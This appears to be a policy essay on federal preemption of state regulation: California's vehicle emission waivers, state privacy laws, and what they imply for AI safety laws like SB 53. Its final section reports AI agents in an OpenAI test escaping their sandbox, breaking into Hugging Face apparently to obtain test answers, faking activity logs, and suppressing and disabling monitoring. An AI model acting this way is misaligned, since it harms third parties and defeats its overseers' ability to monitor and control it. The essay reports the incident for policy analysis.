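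A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards, however many states want to regulate. This was a compromise, according to the State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), because manufacturers had feared "fifty-one separate sets" of requirements. The arrangement also gave the federal government a testing ground for rules. In 1988, California required carmakers to install systems that monitor emission controls, two years before Congress did. Federal car standards that began with the 1994 model year copied ones that California had adopted in 1989. By September 2026, 17 states had adopted California standards, according to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026).

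### A refusal and a withdrawal, both reversed

EPA first refused one of California's requests outright in December 2007, when the state sought to enforce its first greenhouse gas standards for cars. In its formal notice, EPA (2008) relied on the second ground for refusal, finding that California did not need the standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions. It reasoned that climate change affects the whole world, so it did not set California apart as smog did. The Obama administration granted the waiver in July 2009, three and a half years after California applied.

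In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver already in force, which no administration had done before. The waiver, granted in 2013, covered California's greenhouse gas standards and its requirement that carmakers sell some zero-emission vehicles. Section 209 does not mention withdrawal. In 2022, under President Biden, EPA restored the withdrawn part, concluding that it had misused its limited power to reconsider a waiver and had misread the test of California's needs.

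California got its authority back both times after a friendlier administration took office. The 2025 resolutions are harder to undo because they limit what a future EPA may grant.

### How Congress canceled three waivers

Republicans had already tried ordinary legislation. A bill to stop California from limiting sales of gasoline cars passed the House 222–190 in September 2023, the Congressional Research Service reports, but the Senate never acted on it.

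The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a new agency rule without facing a Senate filibuster. After the agency submits the rule, Congress has 60 days of session to pass a resolution disapproving it. The Senate can debate the resolution for at most ten hours and pass it by a simple majority. If the president signs it, the rule loses force, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

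EPA had always said that waivers were not rules, so it had not submitted them to Congress. On February 14, 2025, it announced that three waivers were rules and that it would submit them to Congress. They covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, its sales targets for zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks.

The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, and the Senate parliamentarian both disagreed with EPA. The House passed the resolutions anyway, with 35 Democrats voting for the one against the car standards. Several Republican senators were reluctant to overrule the parliamentarian, so the Senate changed its procedure on May 21 to accept as a rule anything an agency submitted as one. It then passed all three resolutions by narrow majorities, and President Trump signed them on June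 12.

### Is a waiver a rule?

Federal administrative law divides most agency decisions into rules, which set law or policy for the future, and orders, which settle a particular matter. Granting a license produces an order, and the legal definition of a license includes a "statutory exemption". A waiver fits that term well, since EPA decides only whether California may enforce standards that California wrote. Even if a waiver were a rule, the Congressional Review Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", and a waiver is addressed to one state.

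California has the better argument on the definition. Opponents can reply that a waiver affects a national industry and many other states, but those effects come from California's standards and from Congress's decision to let other states copy them.

California may still lose its lawsuit. It and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, arguing that the process violated the Congressional Review Act, the separation of powers and the Constitution's protections for states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *California v. United States*, a summary of its filings, that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the act. The act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it.

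The federal government also benefits because both chambers passed each resolution and the president signed it, which is all the Constitution requires for a statute. Congress can depart from its earlier definition of a rule, and the Senate sets its own procedures. Each resolution identifies the waiver that Congress meant to cancel, which weakens any argument by the states that canceling a "rule" has no effect on something that was never a rule. The states will probably lose unless a court finds a constitutional limit on how Congress may revoke a state's authority.

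The case has moved slowly. On February 19, 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's request to dismiss it. He saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but thought the states' argument was untested, according to *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026). *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he seemed open to dismissing at least some claims because of an earlier Ninth Circuit decision on the Congressional Review Act. In July the Ninth Circuit ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers had a right to join the defense, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The suit was still pending in September, with no known ruling on the merits.

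### Four more waivers, and an injunction

In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, which it had granted between 2009 and 2024. One covered lawn and garden equipment. The others covered California's older standards for cars, including the ones EPA had restored in 2022. California could fall back on those standards after losing its newer ones, so a second set of resolutions would have hurt the state much more than the first.

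This time California sued before Congress voted. EPA argued that the law allows Congress to review waivers and bars courts from intervening, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell was unsure at an August hearing whether she could hear the case. But she also worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide" which of their decisions were rules.

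On September 2 she ruled for California and issued a preliminary injunction. She reasoned that EPA had either made a new decision to reclassify the waivers, which a court could review, or given Congress misleading reports. She wrote that EPA could not call the waivers rules when dealing with Congress and then disown the consequences, because such "gamesmanship" undermines "honest compliance with the law" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). She ordered the agency to do what it could to restore the earlier situation. Lawmakers had planned to vote as soon as that month.

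The timing helped California because Howell could give orders to an agency without striking down an act of Congress. The states need Gilliam to strike one down.

The holder of a federal license usually has a right to notice and a chance to correct problems before an agency withdraws it. California argued that reclassifying the waivers as rules could also let EPA skip this step. The Justice Department is separately suing the state, claiming that its greenhouse gas standards and sales requirements conflict with the federal fuel economy statute of 1975. A state with a valid waiver under one federal law can therefore still face a preemption claim under another.

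### Can EPA give up its power and keep the ban?

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Motor Vehicle Greenhouse Gas* (2026) withdrew this endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, on the ground that section 202(a) gives the agency no power to set standards in response to global climate change.

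EPA maintains that states remain preempted from regulating these emissions even if it has no power over them itself. Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025), in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission*, object that when the federal government claims the act preempts state climate laws, it usually points to EPA's power to set national standards, a power EPA now denies having. The FCC lost *Mozilla* partly because it had similarly disclaimed the authority it needed to block state net neutrality laws.

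For standards on new vehicles, EPA is still more likely to win. Congress itself wrote the ban in section 209(a), whereas the FCC tried to preempt state laws by its own order. The ban covers emission standards for new vehicles whether or not EPA regulates a particular gas, and EPA still regulates other pollutants from the same vehicles, as the American Public Power Association notes. In *Freightliner*, the truck brake case, the preemption clause applied only while a federal standard was "in effect", a condition that section 209(a) does not contain.

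As a result, greenhouse gases from new cars could go unregulated unless California has a waiver. EPA might use its new reading of section 202(a) to refuse one, claiming that if the section does not cover greenhouse gases, California's limits on them are inconsistent with it. California would answer that this ground for refusal concerns whether carmakers have the time and technology to comply.

EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding helps states more in areas that section 209(a) doesn't cover. Several states and cities have sued oil companies over climate damage, and New York and Vermont have passed laws charging the companies for it. No express preemption clause clearly forbids these suits or laws, so the companies rely heavily on implied preemption. Georgetown Law's *After EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding* argues that the repeal weakens any claim that federal law occupies the field.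 The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear a case about such suits, but *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) cautions that the Court may decide it lacks jurisdiction.

They also report that industry largely did not ask EPA to rescind the finding. Ford, truck makers and the main oil lobby commented on the plan, and many commenters worried about lawsuits and new state rules. A company that dislikes strict federal regulation may still want some federal rules, because it can cite them as a defense against the states.

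### Carmakers changed sides

Carmakers have supported California when they expected its standards to last. In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to weaken the federal standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing greenhouse gas emissions from the cars they sold nationwide. Volvo joined later. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the original four, then closed it without bringing a case.

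General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead backed the federal government in court. General Motors switched sides within weeks of Biden's election in November 2020, and the other two followed in early 2021. But General Motors and Toyota were among the companies that lobbied for relief from California's standards in 2025, according to Shepardson.

Part of the reason was that the targets were hard to meet. California wanted zero-emission vehicles, including some plug-in hybrids, to make up 35 percent of a carmaker's sales in the 2026 model year and 100 percent by 2035. In 2024 they made up about a quarter of new car sales in California, and much less in most states that had copied the rule. Maryland and Vermont had already relaxed enforcement before the Senate voted.

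A state also can't count on a signed agreement to preserve a regulation that federal law forbids. In 2023 the main truck makers promised California that they would meet its standards even if a court or the federal government removed the state's authority to enforce them. Four of them sued in August 2025 to get out of the agreement, and the Justice Department took their side. That October a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing it.

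### Did the resolutions change what companies build?

The resolutions removed California's authority to enforce the new sales targets, and carmakers have since cut back their plans for electric vehicles. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge, saying it expected slower electric vehicle adoption because the government had ended tax incentives and loosened emission rules. That December, Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion and stopped making the fully electric version of its F-150 pickup.

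It is hard to say how much of this came from the loss of the waivers. According to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*, Congress also ended a subsidy of up to $7,500 for each electric vehicle and eliminated penalties for missing fuel economy standards. Sales in California suggest that the subsidy mattered a lot to buyers. The zero-emission share of new car sales there reached a record of about 29 percent in the quarter before the subsidy ended on September 30, 2025, then fell sharply.

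The resolutions probably affected long-term plans more than immediate sales. Carmakers design vehicles years before selling them, and the targets had guaranteed a growing market in California and the states that copied it. Even if California wins its lawsuit, companies may by then have canceled models they cannot quickly bring back.

### Who enforces environmental law

The California Air Resources Board, which enforces the state's vehicle standards, has well over a thousand employees and its own testing laboratories. In 2014 university researchers found that some Volkswagen diesels polluted far more on the road than in official tests. The board's engineers ran their own tests and kept questioning the company until it admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat on the official tests.

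In most other areas of environmental law, states enforce federal programs. EPA authorizes a state to issue permits, inspect factories and penalize violations, but keeps the power to step in. The Environmental Council of the States, which represents state regulators, says states run more than 90 percent of the programs federal law allows them to take over.

Federal enforcement has fallen steeply. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, counted 16 civil lawsuits that the Justice Department filed for EPA in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 86 in the first year of his first term and 127 in the first year of Obama's second. In July 2025, EPA said it was cutting its staff by 23 percent, from 16,155 to 12,448.

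States were poorly placed to make up the difference. The same group found that between 2010 and 2024, 27 states cut their environmental agencies' budgets, adjusted for inflation, and 31 cut staff. California and a few others have continued to invest, but no national figures show that states have replaced the missing federal cases. Many states also depend on federal grants to run these programs, so federal cuts can reduce state enforcement too.

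AI regulators start with much less capacity for testing. California's Office of Emergency Services has no laboratories comparable to the Air Resources Board's, so it would struggle to discover through its own tests that a developer's report had understated what a model could do.

### Licensing one state to regulate AI more strictly

Congress could copy this arrangement for AI by setting a federal standard for frontier developers and letting only one state set its own, stricter standard. Other states could then choose between the two. If Congress again favored the state that acted first, it would choose California, which passed SB 53 in September 2025.

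Under a similar exemption for AI laws, companies would face at most two sets of rules, and the federal government could learn from the stricter set before adopting parts of it. This would address most complaints about a patchwork of state laws while still allowing some state experiments. Congress probably has the power to create such an exemption. Ohio and other states argued that the Clean Air Act violated their equal sovereignty by favoring California, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

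The comparison with cars is imperfect because a carmaker can build two versions of a car, while a stricter state rule on training frontier models would tend to apply everywhere. Disclosure and reporting rules are easier to limit to one state, because a company can file an additional document there without changing its model.

Under a similar system for AI, New York and Illinois could keep only requirements that matched California's, so Illinois would have to give up its annual audit unless California adopted one. Their laws would also depend on California keeping its federal permission. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act covers only standards for which California has a waiver, so when Congress canceled three of California's waivers, other states also lost the authority to enforce their matching standards.

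Delay would be more dangerous for AI than for cars because AI developers replace their models so quickly. California could not enforce its first greenhouse gas standards while it waited years for a waiver. If Congress created a waiver system for AI, it should let a state's rules take effect after perhaps 60 days unless the federal agency proved a specific fault in court. It should also forbid the agency to withdraw a waiver simply because a new administration disagreed with the old one.

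A better design would replace the waiver with an exemption that Congress writes into the statute. California would then need no agency's approval, and no agency could send its approval back to Congress as a "rule", so opponents would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal the exemption. Congress could also make the ban on other states' rules apply only while a federal safety standard was in effect. That would prevent a federal agency from abandoning regulation while continuing to block the states.

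Even this would leave California with less freedom than it has now, since SB 53 needs no federal permission and no federal statute limits how strict the state may be. California would have good reason to prefer a federal minimum that every state could exceed, and to accept a special exemption only if Congress was otherwise likely to preempt its law completely.

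## Privacy: state laws that fill a gap Congress left

Congress has not passed a general consumer privacy law, so California has never needed federal permission to protect its residents' personal data, whereas it needs permission to set stricter car exhaust rules than the federal government's. Federal statutes cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports, but Congress has otherwise "largely chosen to leave state laws in place", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025). Apart from the FTC's general ban on deception, state law decides most of what an ordinary shop, app or website may do with its customers' data.

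### California's two privacy acts

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, had enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November ballot. He offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a similar law by the end of June. They did so in about a week, with no votes against. Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, which would have let consumers sue over many more kinds of violation and been much harder to amend.

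The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what a business has collected about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 each. The act left enforcement of the rest to the attorney general.

Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020, partly because companies kept lobbying to weaken the act. Proposition 24 passed with 56 percent of the vote. It added a right to correct errors and a right to limit the use of sensitive data, and it created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American agency devoted to privacy. It guaranteed the agency at least $10 million a year and allowed legislators to amend the act only in ways that further its purpose. Those terms protect the act from lobbyists in Sacramento, but Congress could still preempt it.

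### How Virginia's version spread

By June 2026, 24 states had general consumer privacy laws, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined that year. Some counts are 23 because they exclude Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026). The laws all apply to out-of-state businesses that serve the state's residents or collect data about them, according to the blog TeachPrivacy.

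Most of these states modeled their laws on a Washington State bill rather than on California's law. Washington legislators had considered the bill since 2019 but never passed it, largely because they could not agree on whether consumers should be able to sue. Virginia enacted a version in 2021. Its chief sponsor, State Senator Dave Marsden, told The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft (*Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, 2022). Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, based on confidential company documents, reports that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years.

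Virginia's law gives people much the same basic rights as California's, including the right to opt out of targeted advertising, but it differs in who can enforce those rights and how far it limits companies. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Employees and business contacts have no rights under the law. A company may collect whatever it reasonably needs for the purposes in its own privacy notice, so it can collect more by listing more purposes. Connecticut's attorney general has called the same rule in that state's law an "exploitable standard".

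Industry lobbyists thought Virginia's bill moved quickly because nobody was fighting over private lawsuits, according to Morning Consult's *Virginia's Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint*. Bills that did allow such suits faced more opposition. Vermont's governor vetoed one in 2024. In Kentucky, Republican State Senator Whitney Westerfield introduced a stronger bill than Virginia's and described "a lot of people demanding that my bill not advance", among them the state chamber of commerce, AT&T and Amazon. Kentucky then passed a law modeled on Virginia's.

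*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), given to a House subcommittee on behalf of the privacy group EPIC, concludes that the spread of these laws shows the industry's lobbying power rather than approval of the protections. That is mostly convincing, but the model is also practical for a small legislature because the text is ready to use, companies already know how to comply with it, and it needs no new agency.

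States have also kept revising the privacy laws that lobbyists shaped. Nine states amended theirs in 2025, according to JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026*. Twelve now require companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of data sales on every site at once. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. It also lets companies collect only what they need to provide the product a customer asked for, a rule it took from a failed federal bill. A weak law with industry support can therefore lead to a stronger one, as long as the state remains free to amend it.

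### Three federal bills

Congress came closest to a national privacy law in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 that July, when only five states had general privacy laws. The bill would have overridden most of their requirements while preserving some state statutes, including Illinois's law on biometric data. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, would not bring it to a House vote because California's leaders objected to the preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, also withheld her support.

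Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* found that few if any experts outside California thought the state's privacy act was stronger than the ADPPA. The state's better reason for objecting to the bill was that a federal ceiling would have stopped it from improving its law later, and Congress rarely updates privacy statutes. Californians lost little when the bill died, much less than people in the 26 states that still have no general privacy law.

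Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from the same state, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Unlike the ADPPA, it would have let people sue immediately (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Senator Ted Cruz opposed this right to sue. Some House Republicans objected to a provision against discriminatory uses of data, and when McMorris Rodgers removed it, Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. The committee canceled its vote in June.

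House Republicans wrote the next bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats and introduced it in April 2026. Congress's official record of the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) lists its sponsors, two of whom are also involved in the fight over state AI laws. Jay Obernolte co-authored the FRONTIER Act, and Nick Langworthy asked the Commerce Department to list New York's RAISE Act as onerous.

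| | ADPPA, 2022 | APRA, 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preempts most general privacy laws, with exceptions | Preempts most general privacy laws, with exceptions | Preempts any law that "relates to" the bill |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, after a delay | Yes, from the start | No |
| Data a company may collect | What a product or service needs, plus listed uses | What a product or service needs, plus listed uses | What it needs for purposes it discloses |
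| Could California's agency enforce it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Progress | Approved by committee | Approved by subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds that the 2026 bill most resembles the narrowest state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Iowa and Utah. The bill would thus make the weak model that companies promoted in the states a national ceiling. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026), business groups welcomed a standard that would build on "state privacy frameworks". California's privacy agency told Congress that the bill would take protections away from more than 100 million Americans, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026).

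Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida said at the June hearing that whether the law protects Americans' data "depends entirely on which state they're in", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). This is a reasonable complaint from the bill's supporters, and Congress could fix the problem with a federal minimum, which would help people in unprotected states without removing anyone's existing rights.

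The committee had not voted on the bill by August 30, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first. Only two of the 49 federal privacy proposals introduced since January 2025 had become law by September. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) identifies them as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent, and a law about homebuyers' data.

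In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) calls preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues, meaning negotiators can settle them only by political choice after agreeing on the rest. Kerry has long proposed that states give up their general privacy laws in exchange for strong federal consumer rights, including some right to sue. This trade gets harder as more states pass such laws, because more members of Congress would have to vote to reduce their own constituents' protections.

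Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to preempt state laws after conflicting ones have started to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. For privacy, that moment was probably 2022. Only three states regulate frontier developers, so it may not have come yet for AI safety.

### Federal floors, federal ceilings and *Jones v. Google*

Many of the narrower federal privacy statutes let states set stricter requirements. The rules under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, override contrary state laws unless those laws protect patients more strictly. Fitzgerald points out that states have not responded to such federal minimums by passing large numbers of new laws, and argues that a high enough minimum gives them little reason to add more.

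She also lists the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a minimum, which is only partly right. States may add to some of its protections, but the act bars them from regulating certain subjects, such as several duties of the banks that supply information to credit bureaus. State laws that go further than the act must still use its definition of a "firm offer of credit or insurance," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*. Congress adopted most of these limits in 1996 and set them to expire at the start of 2004. Shortly before that date, it made them permanent in a law that also gave consumers free annual credit reports. The internet tax ban, also temporary at first, became permanent in much the same way.

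CAN-SPAM, the federal anti-spam law of 2003, restricted the states more. California had just passed a law barring companies from sending advertising email without the recipient's consent, with damages of $1,000 per message. Congress instead allowed such email until the recipient objected, and it overrode state laws on commercial email except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. The federal act took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's law was due to start. Maryland's law against misleading commercial email survived under the exception, as Hunton's *Federal Preemption of State Law* describes.

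A state law can also survive by requiring the same thing as the federal one. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act makes websites get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Only the FTC, some other federal regulators and state attorneys general can enforce it. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with" the act's treatment of the same activities.

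In *Jones v. Google*, children and their parents sued Google and several owners of YouTube channels, including Hasbro and Mattel. They claimed the companies had tracked children without parental consent in order to show them targeted advertising. The families could not sue under the federal act, so they relied on state privacy and consumer protection law. A trial judge held that the act preempted their claims because it already covered the conduct they complained of.

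The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in December 2022. It held that a state duty is not "inconsistent" with a federal duty when both forbid the same conduct, and that an additional way to enforce a rule does not contradict the rule. The court also rejected implied preemption because it saw no sign that Congress wanted to protect companies from state claims over conduct that federal law prohibits. The FTC later filed a brief agreeing. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $30 million to settle the lawsuit.

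That reasoning would help California if Congress copied SB 53's duties into a federal statute and preempted only "inconsistent" state laws, because the state could keep enforcing duties that matched the federal ones. It would help much less against a clause like the SECURE Data Act's, since a state law that duplicates a federal duty plainly "relates to" it. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warns that the clause could reach even claims based on judge-made law. Companies would still have to prove preemption one state law at a time, and California's privacy act would be hard to preempt completely because it covers employees' data, which the federal bill leaves out.

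### An agency, an attorney general or a private lawsuit

Illinois and Texas passed similar laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2008 and 2009. Both require a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing this data for commercial use. In Illinois, people can sue a company that violates their rights under the law for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Comparing results in the two states is a rough test of who should enforce such a law.

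Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. The company agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November, Facebook shut the feature down worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion face scans. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, but the cost of the lawsuit probably also influenced the decision.

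Texas first sued under its own law in February 2022, about 13 years after passing it. The suit targeted Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the feature that Facebook had just abandoned, and Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over face and voice data, location tracking and its private browsing mode. Texas got more money than Illinois residents did, but their private lawsuit came seven years earlier and probably did more to change Facebook's behavior.

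Private lawsuits cost the state very little because lawyers bring them in the hope of a fee. Companies bear the cost, which is sometimes far out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the biometric law every time it scans a person without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, Illinois legislators limited each person to a single recovery. Because of the law, Sony never sold its robot dog, which recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois.

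An attorney general can choose the most serious cases and hire private firms for large ones, as Texas did against Meta. But the choice also depends on the attorney general's politics and interests, and Texans had no other way to enforce their biometric law while it went unused. Neither of the billion-dollar settlements came from the Virginia-style privacy act that Texas passed in 2023. Where a law requires that companies be given time to fix violations, an attorney general may have no case if the company stops in time. Fitzgerald objects that the 45-day period in the SECURE Data Act would have protected the insurer Allstate, which Texas accuses of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data.

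California's agency employs dozens of people and has been slower than its supporters hoped. Voters created it in November 2020, and it issued its first fine under the main privacy act in March 2025, for $632,500 against Honda. Later that year it fined a clothing retailer and Tractor Supply, a chain of farm stores. The three fines totaled about $2.3 million, less than a quarter of the agency's guaranteed annual budget. Tractor Supply's $1.35 million fine, less than 0.01 percent of the company's annual sales, was still the agency's largest settlement in March 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *US State Privacy Law Tracker (2026)* (2026).

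Fines that small will not deter a large company. The agency's main advantage is its ability to do what lawsuits do poorly. It has written detailed rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. In January 2026 it opened a website where Californians can submit a single request asking every registered data broker to delete their data. A court can order one defendant to delete data, but it would not build a system for hundreds of companies that nobody has sued.

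National totals are weak evidence of which route works best. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that states issued $3.425 billion in privacy fines in 2025, according to EWSolutions' *State privacy law compliance*. Secure Privacy puts reported penalties against US companies at $1.4 billion. Google's settlement with Texas alone would make up nearly all of the lower figure, so neither total shows that states are penalizing many companies.

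Tests of compliance have not been very encouraging. In 2020 Consumer Reports had volunteers try to opt out of data sales at 214 data brokers in California. At more than 40 percent of the sites, at least one of three testers could not find the required link. In 2025 its researchers checked whether 40 online retailers obeyed the browser setting that opts people out, and 12 appeared to ignore it. The tests covered different companies and duties, so they cannot show whether compliance improved. Consumers cannot sue over either duty, and many companies evidently did not expect an official to check.

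### What carries over to AI safety

Privacy law shows that states can regulate a national industry for years while Congress does nothing. It also suggests that AI safety laws will spread most easily in the form companies already accept. SB 53, like Virginia's privacy act, takes that form, and states that copy it will probably keep it. States will find it harder to pass laws that require developers to do something expensive, and Congress could adopt the mildest state law as a national ceiling.

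Privacy enforcement is a less useful model for AI safety laws because privacy violations are easier to see. Consumer Reports needed only a web browser for its tests, and the Tractor Supply case began with a complaint from one customer. Nobody can tell by using a chatbot whether its developer ran the safety tests it described or left out a bad result. The evidence is on the company's computers, and only its employees, auditors or an official with legal power to demand documents will see it.

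Private lawsuits seem to have done the most to change Facebook's behavior, but they would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Illinois residents could sue as soon as a company scanned their faces, but a careless risk assessment injures nobody until something goes wrong, and by then the damage could exceed what any company can pay. Lawsuits could still help in narrower cases, such as when a company punishes an employee for reporting a danger.

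The large Texas settlements are also a poor guide to what a state could win from an AI developer. Privacy penalties grow with the number of people affected, and Meta had millions of users in Texas, but a missing safety framework may count as a single violation however many people it endangers. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 1,400 violations to match what Meta paid.

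States still need officials who understand AI models and have the power to inspect a developer's records. New York's new AI office is the closest equivalent to California's privacy agency. If the office takes as long as that agency did to complete its first major case, it will complete one in 2031.

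## The OpenAI agent break-in: state enforcement where no federal rule applies

When AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers in July 2026, Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier developers and nobody had challenged California's SB 53 in court. California was free to act, but its officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack. The state's attorney general has since sued OpenAI under much older laws. The case suggests that a state can take a frontier developer to court without federal help, but will struggle to find out what the developer has been doing.

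### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to an environment with no direct internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but injured nobody.

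Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had missed or misjudged several warnings. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

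### Why California said OpenAI did not have to report it

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of them require actual harm.

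| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, the damage was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

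In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the agents had clearly deceived OpenAI, since they might have just used every available means to finish their task. Later evidence makes deception easier to show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena think the incident at least arguably falls outside the exclusion.

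They consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But an incident can meet this condition without causing any damage, because the condition depends on what the incident demonstrates. That hundreds of agents coordinated an attack nobody ordered is some evidence that a model could carry out the unsupervised cyberattacks SB 53 is meant to prevent. Snow's reading was reasonable on August 10 but became harder to defend after METR published its findings later that month.

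OpenAI made another disclosure in October that fits the definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did so by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

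California would not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

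Other states demanded answers before California did. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in pressing OpenAI to explain the attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that month under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It did admit losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

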